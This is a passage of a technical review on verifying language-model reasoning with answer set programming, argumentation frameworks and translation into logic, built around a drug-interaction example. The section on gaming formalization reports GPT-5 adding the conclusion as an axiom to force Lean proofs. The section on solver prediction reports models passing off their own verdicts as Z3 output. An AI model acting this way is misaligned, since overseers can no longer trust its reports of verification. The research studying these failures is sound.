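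$$S = \{\, a \in A \;\mid\; \text{no member of } S \text{ attacks } a \,\}$$

In Clingo, two rules are enough to compute the stable extensions. The rest of the program lists Ana's arguments and attacks:

```
in(X)  :- argument(X), not out(X).
out(X) :- in(Y), attacks(Y, X).

argument(ibuprofen).  argument(interaction).  argument(stopped).
attacks(interaction, ibuprofen).
attacks(stopped, interaction).
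```

Nothing attacks `stopped`, so it is in. It attacks `interaction`, which is therefore out. `ibuprofen` then has no accepted attacker, so it is also in. The program has one answer set, which accepts `ibuprofen`. Without the third statement, `interaction` would be in and `ibuprofen` would be out.

Now suppose the hospital still lists warfarin, and nobody knows whether the list or the newer statement is right. The two arguments attack each other:

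```
argument(listed).
attacks(listed, stopped).  attacks(stopped, listed).
```

This program has two answer sets. One accepts `stopped` and `ibuprofen`, and the other accepts `listed` and `interaction`. Ibuprofen is therefore only a credulous consequence, and a cautious checker would not pass it.

Some frameworks have no stable extension, for example when an argument attacks itself or three arguments attack one another in a circle. Clingo then reports UNSATISFIABLE. Diller and colleagues give an example with eight arguments and no stable extension, although three of the arguments are acceptable under other definitions.

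One such definition is the grounded extension, which always exists and is unique. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes how to compute it. The procedure starts with the empty set and, in each round, collects every argument that the current set defends, meaning that the set attacks all of the argument's attackers. With Ana's original three arguments, the first round accepts `stopped`, which has no attackers, and the second adds `ibuprofen`. Once `listed` is in the framework, every argument has an attacker, so the procedure accepts nothing, which is sensible when two records conflict and nobody has decided between them.

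### Building the arguments from rules

Dung's framework needs someone to list the attacks between arguments, whereas ASPIC+, a system for structured argumentation, derives them from rules. In Diller and colleagues' definition, a knowledge base contains facts, which are certain, and assumptions, which are open to challenge. It also contains strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which allow exceptions, and it lists which statements are contrary to which. An argument is a single fact or assumption, or a chain of rules that starts from facts or assumptions.

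Arguments can attack each other in three ways:

| Attack | Target | Objection in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An assumption | Ana no longer takes warfarin |
| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible rule | Ana must not take ibuprofen |
| Undercutting | The use of a defeasible rule | The rule for headaches doesn't cover people on blood thinners |

Nothing can attack a fact or a strict rule. If the system enters the hospital's warfarin record as a fact, it cannot use a later note from the doctor to challenge that record. The system should therefore enter retrieved records that may be out of date as assumptions.

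ASPIC+ can express any ordinary answer set program. The condition `not contraindicated(ana, ibuprofen)` becomes an assumption whose contrary is `contraindicated(ana, ibuprofen)`. Deriving the contraindication then undermines every argument that relies on the assumption. Diller and colleagues note that the stable extensions correspond to the program's answer sets. For Ana's rules, ASPIC+ and answer set programming give the same result, but ASPIC+ also identifies the objection that defeated the conclusion, and it can use the grounded extension when no stable extension exists.

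The software for ASPIC+ is less developed than Clingo. Most ASPIC+ methods accept only rules without variables, so Diller and colleagues built a grounder that replaces variables with constants using Datalog, which is roughly answer set programming without default negation.

### How well models find support and attack

Either approach gives a wrong verdict if the system extracts the wrong relations from the text. In Ana's case, each set of detected attacks leads to a different result:

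| Attacks found | Arguments accepted | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| Both | `stopped`, `ibuprofen` | accepted |
| Only `interaction` on `ibuprofen` | `stopped`, `interaction` | rejected |
| Only `stopped` on `interaction` | `stopped`, `ibuprofen` | accepted |
| Neither | all three | accepted |

The last row is the most dangerous. A framework without attacks accepts every argument, so a system that finds no objections will approve anything.

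Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested how well models recover the statements in a conversation and the support and attack links between them. Their most precise setup was Qwen2.5 14B with five solved examples in the prompt. Precision is the share of the model's links that were right, and recall is the share of the human-annotated links that it found:

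| Conversations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BBC *Question Time* debates | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Reddit comments on the 2016 US election debates | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Players solving a mystery game together | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The models had the most trouble deciding which statements were linked. Once they had the right pair, they labelled support almost perfectly and attack fairly well. They often missed links between distant statements and links that depend on context, such as the one between "You are wrong" and "he's killing it". The scores also include mistakes in dividing the text into statements. The models have only 12 to 14 billion parameters, so a frontier model would probably do better, and a short, well-organized argument should be easier. Still, if a model had a 0.22 probability of finding each link, independently, it would find both of Ana's attacks only about 5% of the time.

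*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) summarizes studies that found prompted models can beat older specialized classifiers at labelling relations. The studies also found that results depend on the wording of the prompt and that models have difficulty detecting implicit criticism. This difficulty is a serious weakness here because people often object indirectly, for instance by asking "Isn't she on warfarin?"

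A second model can review the extracted relations, but it makes mistakes. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (October 2026), Bąba and Chudziak tested Gemini 3.7 Flash as a reviewer on 112 short texts with human-drawn argument graphs. They planted structural faults, such as duplicate identifiers and circular support, and the reviewer caught between 93% and 100% of each type in all three runs. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs and changed its verdict between identical runs on 6.2% of them. It objected more often to graphs with exceptions (13.8%) than to graphs without them (5.6%), in part because it sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

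An ordinary program finds the same structural faults in about a millisecond, without false alarms. Neither the program nor the experiment tests whether a graph's support and attack relations are correct. Bąba and Chudziak propose translating each graph into ASPIC+ and flagging those whose main claim is defeated, but they have not built this step.

### Splitting a claim by its frame

Some systems avoid extracting a whole network of relations by starting from one claim and looking for evidence on each side. Rajasekharan, Zeng and Gupta (2023), in *Argument analysis using Answer Set Programming and Semantics-guided Large Language Models*, do this with FrameNet, a database of about 1,200 common situations, or frames, and the roles in each. Their example is the claim that Russia was responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17:

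1. A language model extracts the claim from a document.
2. The system finds the main verb, "shoot down", and the model picks the matching frame, Downing.
3. For each role in the frame, such as the agent, the aircraft or the weapon, the model writes a sub-claim that needs evidence.
4. The model searches the documents for supporting evidence, exceptions, and replies to those exceptions.
5. The system repeats the process for the opposite claim.
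6. The s(CASP) solver looks for a proof of the claim and can print it as an explanation.

In simplified form, the rules are:

```
claim :- shown(agent), shown(aircraft), shown(weapon), not -claim.
shown(R) :- support(R), not exception(R).
exception(R) :- objection(R), not answered(R).
```

This fits Ana's conversation well, since her headache is a reason for the ibuprofen, the interaction is an exception, and stopping warfarin answers that exception. The frame also makes the model cover points it might otherwise miss. But the claim needs evidence for every role, so it can fail because an article omits a minor detail.

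Rajasekharan and colleagues show the result for one role, the agent, using an article from *The Economist*, and give no accuracy figures. The example also has a weak step. The supporting evidence is a set of intercepted phone calls, and the exception is that a rogue faction might have acted alone. The model's reply to this exception is that intercepted calls or witnesses "could provide evidence" that senior officials were involved. This only raises a possibility, but a program that records it as a reply will discard the exception.

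### Weighting statements by their place in the text

*From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, May 2026) attaches labels to facts and rules. A label can record a statement's time, source, probability and role in the argument. The system runs the same program under several settings, including one that checks the order of events and one that looks for exceptions that defeat a rule. It then combines the results into a probability that the model's answer is wrong and rejects the answer if that probability exceeds 0.9.

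Some of the weights come from discourse structure, the way a text separates its main points from supporting material. If a text says that a patient has a high fever because of a trip to a malaria region, the fever is the main point and gets a weight of 0.8, while the trip gets 0.2. Background information gets 0.15.

This could be dangerous for Ana. In "Ana, who has been on warfarin since January, has a headache", the warfarin is likely to count as background, even though it decides the case. A statement's prominence reflects what the writer considered important, and the writer may have overlooked the interaction.

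Galitsky created three test sets of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from existing benchmarks and made about 2% of the answers wrong by adding details that didn't fit. A fourth set contains 1,200 descriptions of patients' complaints, written to make errors hard to detect. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1:

| Test set | Plain logic program | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TruthfulQA) | 0.62 | 0.85 |
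| Medical questions | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Everyday inferences (e-SNLI) | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Patients' complaints | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The method did worse than a plain logic program on the patients' complaints, although according to the abstract it "consistently outperforms" simpler logical checks. Its gains on the other test sets are based on about 20 wrong answers per set, and Galitsky adjusted the discourse weights to improve performance.

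Twelve specialists also judged 150 answers each, before and after seeing the system's report, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. Some of that gain may come from judging each answer twice, since nobody judged the answers a second time without the report.

### Combining argument strength with an ontology

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Calabria system that gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Supporting arguments raise that strength, and attacking arguments lower it. In one example, the argument that a carbon tax reduces emissions starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.712, because an attacking argument of strength 0.6 nearly cancels out a supporting argument of strength 0.8.

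The system stores the arguments in a knowledge graph with their authors and topics, and adds an ontology written in a description logic. A user can then ask for all climate arguments that left-wing parties made and right-wing parties attacked. A consistency check against the ontology can also detect, for instance, that the graph lists one party as both left-wing and right-wing. This check covers only the background facts, so two arguments that contradict each other can both pass.

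To estimate an argument's initial strength, the system asks a language model for a number and adjusts it according to how predictable the argument's wording is, so a familiar falsehood could get a high score. To classify relations, it takes the model's probabilities for "attack", "support" and "unrelated", and records an attack or support only if that option's probability exceeds the other two combined.

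Alfano and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on ten debates they had written, each with about ten arguments. With their method, 7.2% of attacks were by speakers on their own arguments, compared with 17.8% for prompting alone. This is encouraging, but they did not compare the relations with human labels. The method linked 80% of all possible pairs, or about 3.6 relations per argument. In the *Question Time* debates, human annotators marked only about two relations for every three statements. The texts differ, but the gap suggests that the method finds too many relations.

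### Does formal argumentation improve the answers?

In November 2026, Han and colleagues tested this directly on questions about debates, such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind. ArgLLM, an earlier method, has a model generate arguments for and against a claim and then computes the claim's strength. Their method, Qnt-Arg, generates arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and takes the claim's initial strength from a decision model, which outputs probabilities instead of text.

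| Method | Accuracy on 2,186 questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash alone | 74.4% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM | 65.7% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral initial strength | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg with the decision model's estimate | 78.4% |

ArgLLM did much worse than asking the model directly. Qnt-Arg did best, but without the decision model's estimate it was about as accurate as DeepSeek alone. The formal calculation added 1.4 percentage points to the decision model's own accuracy.

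Han and colleagues built Qlt-Arg for fact-checking. It treats each retrieved passage as an argument. When two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other, and the grounded extension determines which passages to accept. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it attributed the tear to vomiting. Because the article had the higher credibility score, it defeated the headline, and the model correctly answered no after answering yes without this step.

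Such cases were uncommon. With ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained every passage for 73% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset, so the formal step usually excluded nothing. When Han and colleagues used Qlt-Arg only for questions where it rejected a passage, accuracy on the AVeriTeC fact-checking benchmark rose from 78.0% to 80.5%. ArgRAG, an earlier method that computes a claim's strength from the retrieved passages, scored 62.3%.

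These tests measure correct answers, not logical consistency, and information about which objection defeated a claim might still help a checker. But the results give little reason to expect large gains in accuracy.

### Premises left unsaid

An argument with a missing premise or conclusion is an enthymeme. "Ana has a headache, so she may take ibuprofen" omits the premise that ibuprofen treats headaches. Most readers supply this premise without noticing, but a solver can't derive the conclusion unless the program includes it.

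Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, have a language model propose the missing steps and a solver test them:

1. DeepSeek V3.2 receives the premise and the claim, and writes one to three short statements that lead from one to the other.
2. A parser turns each sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, the type of graph that Hite and colleagues used for puzzles, and a program converts the graphs into logical formulas.
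3. Two smaller neural models compare the parts of these formulas. If two parts are similar enough, such as "tiger walk" and "tiger move", the system treats them as the same statement. It treats conflicting parts as opposites.
4. A solver for classical logic tests whether the premises entail the claim.

Feng and Hunter used two benchmarks in which people had already supplied a suitable missing premise. The table shows how often the system found that the claim followed, on 250 examples per setting where it should:

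| Added premise | ANLI (short stories) | ARCT (online comments) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The benchmark's own | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated steps | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The model's premises helped much more than the benchmarks' own, which made little difference. One likely reason is that the model was shown the claim and told to end there, so its wording probably matched the claim more closely. The first row also shows that the matching is lenient. On ANLI, the system found that the claim followed from the explicit premise alone in about half the cases, although the benchmark is designed around a missing step.

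The same prompt also asked DeepSeek for a chain that leads from the premise to something neutral or to the opposite of the claim. This request was part of the test design, but it shows the main danger of generated premises, which is that a model can supply whatever premise makes an argument valid. For any premise P and claim C, adding "if P, then C" is enough. A model defending ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin can add that the dose is too low to matter, or that the patient stopped taking warfarin last month. The solver will confirm that the conclusion follows, whether or not the added premise is true.

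One way to limit this is to restrict the form of the missing premise. Panisson and Trajano do this in *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents* with argumentation schemes, which are templates for common types of argument. The scheme for relying on an expert requires that the person has a certain role, that people in that role know the subject, and that the person made the claim. If a speaker says only that Mary is a doctor and that she asserts smoking causes cancer, the model adds the premise that doctors know about cancer. Each scheme also comes with critical questions, such as whether Mary is reliable. The template prevents the model from inventing an arbitrary link, but the premise the model adds can still be false.

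A checker can also keep generated premises separate from facts. In Ana's framework, suppose nobody has said that she stopped taking warfarin, but the model proposes it. The fact `argument(stopped)` then gives way to an optional assumption:

```
{ assume(stopped) }.
argument(P) :- assume(P).
:- not in(ibuprofen).
:~ assume(P). [1, P]
```

The constraint requires Clingo to accept the ibuprofen, and the weak constraint makes it use as few assumptions as possible. Its only answer set contains `assume(stopped)`. The system should not report this as a pass, but it can tell the user that ibuprofen is acceptable only if Ana has stopped taking warfarin, and ask her doctor whether she has.

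## How translation into logic goes wrong, and what reduces the errors

When a language model translates English into a logic program, the program may not run, for example because a parenthesis is missing. The model can then use Clingo's error message to try again. The program may also run but mean something different from the text, and then nothing in Clingo's output looks unusual.

Repair loops mainly fix code that doesn't run. In LLM+ASP, revision removed nearly all syntax errors but left about as many errors of meaning, as Ishay and Lee found. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, report a similar pattern for the Z3 solver. GPT-4o translated the law school admission puzzles in AR-LSAT and could use error messages to repair each program a limited number of times:

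| Repairs allowed | Programs that ran | Right answers among those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 96.5% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 37.3% |

With repair, nearly every program ran, but more than half of them gave a wrong answer. The drop in the last row is more likely to come from chance variation between runs than from harm done by the extra repair. Only 2.6% of programs were still broken after two repairs, so a third repair could not have changed 9% of the answers.

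### Six mistranslations

Clingo runs all the wrong versions in this table without an error:

| Error | Sentence | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | Patients may take ibuprofen only if their kidneys are healthy. | `may_take(P, ibuprofen) :- healthy_kidneys(P).` | `:- may_take(P, ibuprofen), not healthy_kidneys(P).` |
| Lost exception | Adults may take ibuprofen unless they take warfarin. | `may_take(P, ibuprofen) :- adult(P).` | `may_take(P, ibuprofen) :- adult(P), not takes(P, warfarin).` |
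| Wrong quantifier | Patients may go home if all their tests are normal. | `go_home(P) :- test(P, T), normal(T).` | `problem(P) :- test(P, T), not normal(T).` `go_home(P) :- patient(P), not problem(P).` |
| "Not known" confused with "false" | Patients who are not pregnant may have an X-ray. | `xray(P) :- patient(P), not pregnant(P).` | `xray(P) :- patient(P), -pregnant(P).` |
| One relation under two names | Ana takes warfarin. Anyone on warfarin needs blood tests. | `takes(ana, warfarin).` `needs_tests(P) :- on(P, warfarin).` | `takes(ana, warfarin).` `needs_tests(P) :- takes(P, warfarin).` |
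| Omitted background premise | Ana is allergic to penicillin, so she must not take amoxicillin. | `allergic(ana, penicillin).` `banned(P, D) :- allergic(P, D).` | The same two lines, plus `kind_of(amoxicillin, penicillin).` `banned(P, D) :- allergic(P, C), kind_of(D, C).` |

It is easy to write the wrong quantifier in ASP. A variable that appears only in the body of a rule means "some", so a rule meant to send a patient home if all their tests are normal can send them home after a single normal test. To express "all", the program has to look for a counterexample, in this case a test that is not normal. Even then, it sends home a patient who has had no tests, which the writer may not have intended.

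Most of these errors make bad advice more likely to pass, because they grant a permission too easily or prevent a warning. The omitted premise can also cause a false alarm. Without that premise, the program cannot derive that amoxicillin is banned for Ana, so it rejects a good argument.

A solver treats mismatched names as unrelated, and *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of `like` and `likes`. Clingo helps somewhat by printing a note when a condition, such as `on(P, warfarin)`, can never match the head of any rule or fact. The note doesn't appear if some other fact uses `on`.

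Other papers give longer lists of errors, and *FormalRx* (2026) distinguishes 28 categories. The checklist in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) includes swapped arguments, wrong numbers, and possibilities stated as facts, as when "ibuprofen can cause bleeding" becomes a rule that everyone who takes it bleeds. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) adds errors in the argument as a whole. A model may invent a premise, leave one out, write premises that contradict one another, or state the conclusion as a premise.

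### Errors in the reference translations

Expert translations contain these errors too. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked samples from two standard datasets for translation into first-order logic. Experts wrote the formulas in FOLIO, and GPT-4 wrote those in MALLS. About 42% of the entries in each sample had a wrong formula. Most of these formulas were well-formed but had the wrong meaning, for instance because they left out information or gave a quantifier the wrong scope.

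A wrong formula often leads to the right answer. Z3's results on FOLIO's original formulas differed from the dataset's answers only 18% of the time. A system's score on such questions can therefore be much higher than the share of sentences it translates faithfully.

The errors in FOLIO's formulas also make models look worse than they are when translations are graded against those formulas. Gemma 4 31B matched 50.9% of the original formulas and 74.2% of the corrected ones.

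### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

A model that writes both the premises and the proof could cheat by choosing premises that make the proof easy. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this using Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean verifies that a conclusion follows from the axioms (statements accepted without proof), but it accepts any axioms the model writes.

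The models attempted each of the test's 303 reasoning problems three times under every condition. In one set of conditions, they wrote the axioms and the proof together. Sometimes the prompt told them which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof. When they were free to choose an answer and chose "true" or "false", they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating here.

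Results were worse when the models had to finish the translation before starting the proof. The prompt told them not to change the axioms, but GPT-5 added new ones in 107 of 909 attempts. A judging model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 of them GPT-5 had added the conclusion as an axiom. This tended to happen after a proof attempt had failed. An ordinary program can easily detect it by comparing the axioms before and after.

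DeepSeek-R1 rarely added axioms, but it made mistakes in translation. One problem gives the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion needs a further premise linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as "won the most medals at the last Olympics", which made the proof trivial. The judging model missed this error and another in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores.

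Kim and colleagues describe individual cases but don't say how often such mistranslations went undetected. When they manually checked 50 of the judge's verdicts, they found six errors the judge had missed and some false alarms.

Separating the two stages also made the answers less stable. On FOLIO, the models gave the same answer in all three attempts for about 70% of the problems, compared with more than 90% when they wrote everything together. One model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about somebody in one attempt and about everybody in another.

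Locking the retrieved facts and the reviewed rules would stop a model from adding its conclusion as a fact, but it would not catch a premise that was already wrong.

### When a model predicts the solver's result

Some systems skip the solver and ask the language model what the solver would return. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with running the solver on 610 examples based on nondisclosure agreements. Each example asks whether a statement follows from a contract clause, contradicts it, or does neither. Five models translated the text into logic and wrote code for the Z3 solver, with three attempts to fix the code if it failed. Each model also gave its own verdict on the formal version.

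| Model | Accuracy of the model's verdict | Accuracy of Z3's verdict | Code still unusable after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The models' own verdicts were more accurate than Z3's results, partly because unusable code counts as a wrong answer for Z3. But the verdicts often did not come from the formulas. Between 15.3% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the model, the models gave a result that looked like solver output but that Z3 had not returned. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Qwen had the highest rate, which falls to 28.6% without the unusable programs.

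A checker that accepts such verdicts loses the main advantage of having a solver, because a model that already treats the ibuprofen as safe can report that the program confirms it.

Language models are also poor substitutes for an answer set solver. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), 14 models had difficulty computing answer sets for complex programs and did even worse on programs from real applications. Newer models may do better, but Clingo gives exact results and takes little compute to run.

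The legal study also shows how hard it is to decide which background premises belong in a program. The researchers prompted the models to write down the assumptions behind a contract. For a clause about returning materials on request, one translation added obligations that continue after the agreement ends, although the clause mentions no such obligations. But contracts do leave a lot unsaid. When the researchers relabelled existing examples by strict logic, 71 conclusions that had counted as following from the contract no longer did.

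One such clause limits confidential information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This does not strictly imply that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the purpose of disclosure might be stated elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest finding the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict and letting a lawyer decide whether to accept them, but they have not yet tested this.

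### Code that compiles and code that is faithful

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested whether well-formed translations into Lean also keep the meaning of the original, using 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. The translating agent was GPT-5.2 with search tools, a drafting tool and error messages from Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed two judging models that compared their meaning with the textbook.

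The difference is 29.5 percentage points. Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges. By majority, they confirmed 54 as real errors, which account for 23.8 of the 29.5 points, and considered the other 13 faithful.

In one of the errors, the textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks almost word for word, but it omits a background premise that a textbook on groups takes for granted, namely that the matrices have inverses. Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but lacks the identity, which makes the formal statement false.

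Error messages from Lean raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 points on average, but 22.1 of those points were translations that the judges rejected. Translations also passed less often after longer repair sessions, with a pass rate of 82.9% when the agent finished in one or two steps and 11.5% when it took 19 to 24.

Newer models make far fewer errors. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.2, the only judge, passed 83.3% of each model's statements, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts. Two newer models reviewed the 54 statements that GPT-5.2 rejected more closely and found only four translation errors. The other rejections were mostly the judge's mistakes or involved unclear textbook statements, as one would expect when real errors become rare.

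Zhang and colleagues did not review the translations that passed, so the newer models' total error rate is unknown. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The improvement is still too large for these limitations to explain. Error rates from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 are probably a poor guide to how often current models mistranslate a clear sentence.

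### What carries over to answer set programming

None of these studies measured translation errors in ASP. Kim's and Zhang's groups used Lean, Wang's and Ni's used Z3, and the dataset audit covers first-order logic. The closest evidence for ASP is still Ishay and Lee's error counts for puzzles.

Models should make the same misreadings when translating into Clingo as into Z3, because a model that overlooks an exception will leave it out in any language. The exact percentages will differ, because models have seen less Clingo code than Z3 code and a patient's medication is a simpler subject than abstract algebra.

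A program that runs without an error is weaker evidence of a correct translation in Clingo than in Lean. A Lean declaration can specify that `takes` relates a person to a drug, and Lean then rejects arguments in the wrong order. Clingo has no such types, so it accepts `takes(warfarin, ana)`.

Missing premises are also more dangerous in ASP. In the legal study, Z3 tended to return "neither" when the translation left something out, whereas default negation in ASP can turn a missing interaction into a permission. Contradictory premises do less damage in ASP than in Lean, where they allow a model to prove anything, because Clingo detects them if the checker first runs the premises alone.

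### Translating back and comparing

Roundtrip verification looks for mistranslations without a correct formula to compare against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
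3. It translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.
5. If they differ, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong first. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones, and compares again, up to three times.

The table shows how often the two formulas were equivalent:

| Rules | Translating model | Diagnosing model | Before repair | After repair |
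|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at identifying which step had caused an error because it almost always picked the first translation. It did this mostly because the prompt told it to examine the steps in order.

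These percentages measure agreement, which is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. To test the link, one of the researchers read 25 of the formulas without knowing their results. One of the 14 that had passed had a detail wrong, compared with three of the 11 that had failed. Errors were more common among the failures, as expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A separate language model compared each original rule with its English back-translation and flagged a change in meaning in about 15% of the rules that passed. The share was the same before and after repair, so repair produced more passes without making them less reliable by this measure.

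The method has a serious weakness, because Z3 never compares anything with the original sentence. Suppose the rule is that adults may take ibuprofen unless they take warfarin, and the first formula loses the exception. An accurate back-translation is "Adults may take ibuprofen", and translating that accurately gives the same formula, so the check passes. If the second and third translations are perfect, the check misses every error in the first. It probably works as well as it does because a rule that is hard to translate the first time is still hard to translate later.

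A person can catch some translation errors by comparing the back-translation with the original. A pharmacist who can't read Clingo code will still notice that "unless they take warfarin" is missing.

Roundtrip verification would need a stricter test of equivalence for ASP. Consider two translations of the same permission:

```
may_take(ana, ibuprofen) :- not contraindicated(ana, ibuprofen).
```

```
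may_take(ana, ibuprofen).
```

The two programs have the same single answer set, but they give different results once we add the fact that ibuprofen is contraindicated for Ana. The test should therefore require strong equivalence, meaning that the two programs have the same answer sets no matter what facts or rules we add to both.

### Drafting several programs and pruning the defective ones

A system can also translate the original text several times and compare the results. Draft-and-Prune does this for multiple-choice questions:

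1. The model writes 20 different plans in ordinary language, each listing the people or things involved and how to express every condition.
2. It turns each plan into a program and gets up to two attempts to repair code that doesn't run.
3. The solver tests every answer option in each program.
4. The system discards a program unless exactly one option fits. If no option fits, the program contradicts the question's format, and if several fit, it is too loose.
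5. The remaining programs vote on the answer.

Pruning raised GPT-4's accuracy on AR-LSAT from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without pruning, generating more programs hardly helped, because many of the extra ones had the same kinds of defects. On three easier benchmarks, accuracy was already close to 100% and pruning made no real difference.

The benefit depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 83.0% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 93.8% with ten drafts. Kimi K2.5 scored about 95.5% either way, which is close to the maximum because nine of the 230 test questions were faulty. The method also uses many more tokens. With GPT-4o, 20 drafts took about 125,000 per question, compared with 2,000 for one step-by-step answer.

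Pruning removes visibly defective programs, but a wrong program can survive if it produces exactly one answer. GPT-4 failed on 51 questions. In 19 no program survived, in 16 all the survivors were wrong, and in the other 16 wrong programs outvoted a correct one.

A consistency checker cannot use the pruning rule, because discarding every program without an answer set would discard the contradictions it is meant to find. But it could compare the verdicts of several translations and flag any differences for a person to review. It could also discard any program that gives the wrong verdict on a few test patients.

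Even if all the translations agree, they may share a mistake. A model that takes "only if" to mean "if" may do so in every draft. Using a second model gives limited protection, since different models tend to make similar mistakes. In the Lean study, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 approved, so the second judge's approval added little information.

### Restricting the vocabulary

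A fixed vocabulary prevents one relation from appearing under two names. Amrollahi and colleagues gave the models a list of almost 200 predicates for each area of law, with types for their arguments. They wrote a first version by hand, had a language model extend it, and removed predicates that combined several ideas.

They did not test the models without the list, so its contribution is unknown. The LLMASP results suggest that such a list helps a lot with extracting facts, since the biggest improvement there came from telling the model which predicates to use. In the dataset audit, the models received the right predicates and their meanings, but Gemma 4 still mistranslated about one in six of the unambiguous FOLIO sentences.

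Like an output grammar, the list can force an error when it lacks something the text needs. If it has no predicate for drugs a patient has stopped taking, "Ana used to take warfarin" may become `takes(ana, warfarin)`. Missing predicates were one reason some traffic and wildlife rules never passed the roundtrip check. Other reasons were exceptions, which sometimes had the opposite meaning after the round trip, and numerical limits that depend on another condition.

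A stricter option is to restrict the English as well. A controlled natural language has a fixed grammar, so a program can translate every permitted sentence reliably. *ASP-Bench* (2026) reports that early systems for ASP worked this way. Hite and colleagues describe a later system that first rewrites ordinary English in the controlled language. This rewriting can also lose an exception, but the result is readable English that the author can check.

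### Human review of rules

Human review is most practical for rules that a system will reuse, such as Ana's, but reviewers do not always agree. In the audit of FOLIO and MALLS, two people with training in logic initially disagreed about whether 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas and 7% of the MALLS formulas were correct. They settled these differences by discussion.

A language model can help human reviewers by choosing which formulas they check first. In the method that Brunello and colleagues tested, a model receives a sentence, its formula and the meanings of the predicates. It judges the formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposes a new one if necessary. The reviewers then concentrate on the doubtful cases. With this guidance, the dataset reached 90% accuracy after they had reviewed less than 20% of it. Without guidance, they would have had to review more than 76%.

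This works because the model rarely rejects a correct formula. Gemma 4 rejected only about 3% of those in FOLIO. But nobody looks at the errors the model approves. An accuracy of 90% may be good enough for a benchmark, but a hospital should not use a set of drug rules in which one in ten is wrong. Someone should read every rule that affects safety and use the model's judgment only as a second opinion.

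Reviewers can also test the rules by running them. ASP-Bench checks whether a program's solutions meet the problem's requirements, since two correct programs may look quite different. A pharmacist could describe a dozen patients and give the right answer for each, to be compared with the answers the rules produce. If the translation dropped an exception for warfarin, a test patient who takes warfarin would expose the error. These tests find only the mistakes someone thought to test for, so reviewers still need to read the rules.

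### Sentences with several correct formalizations

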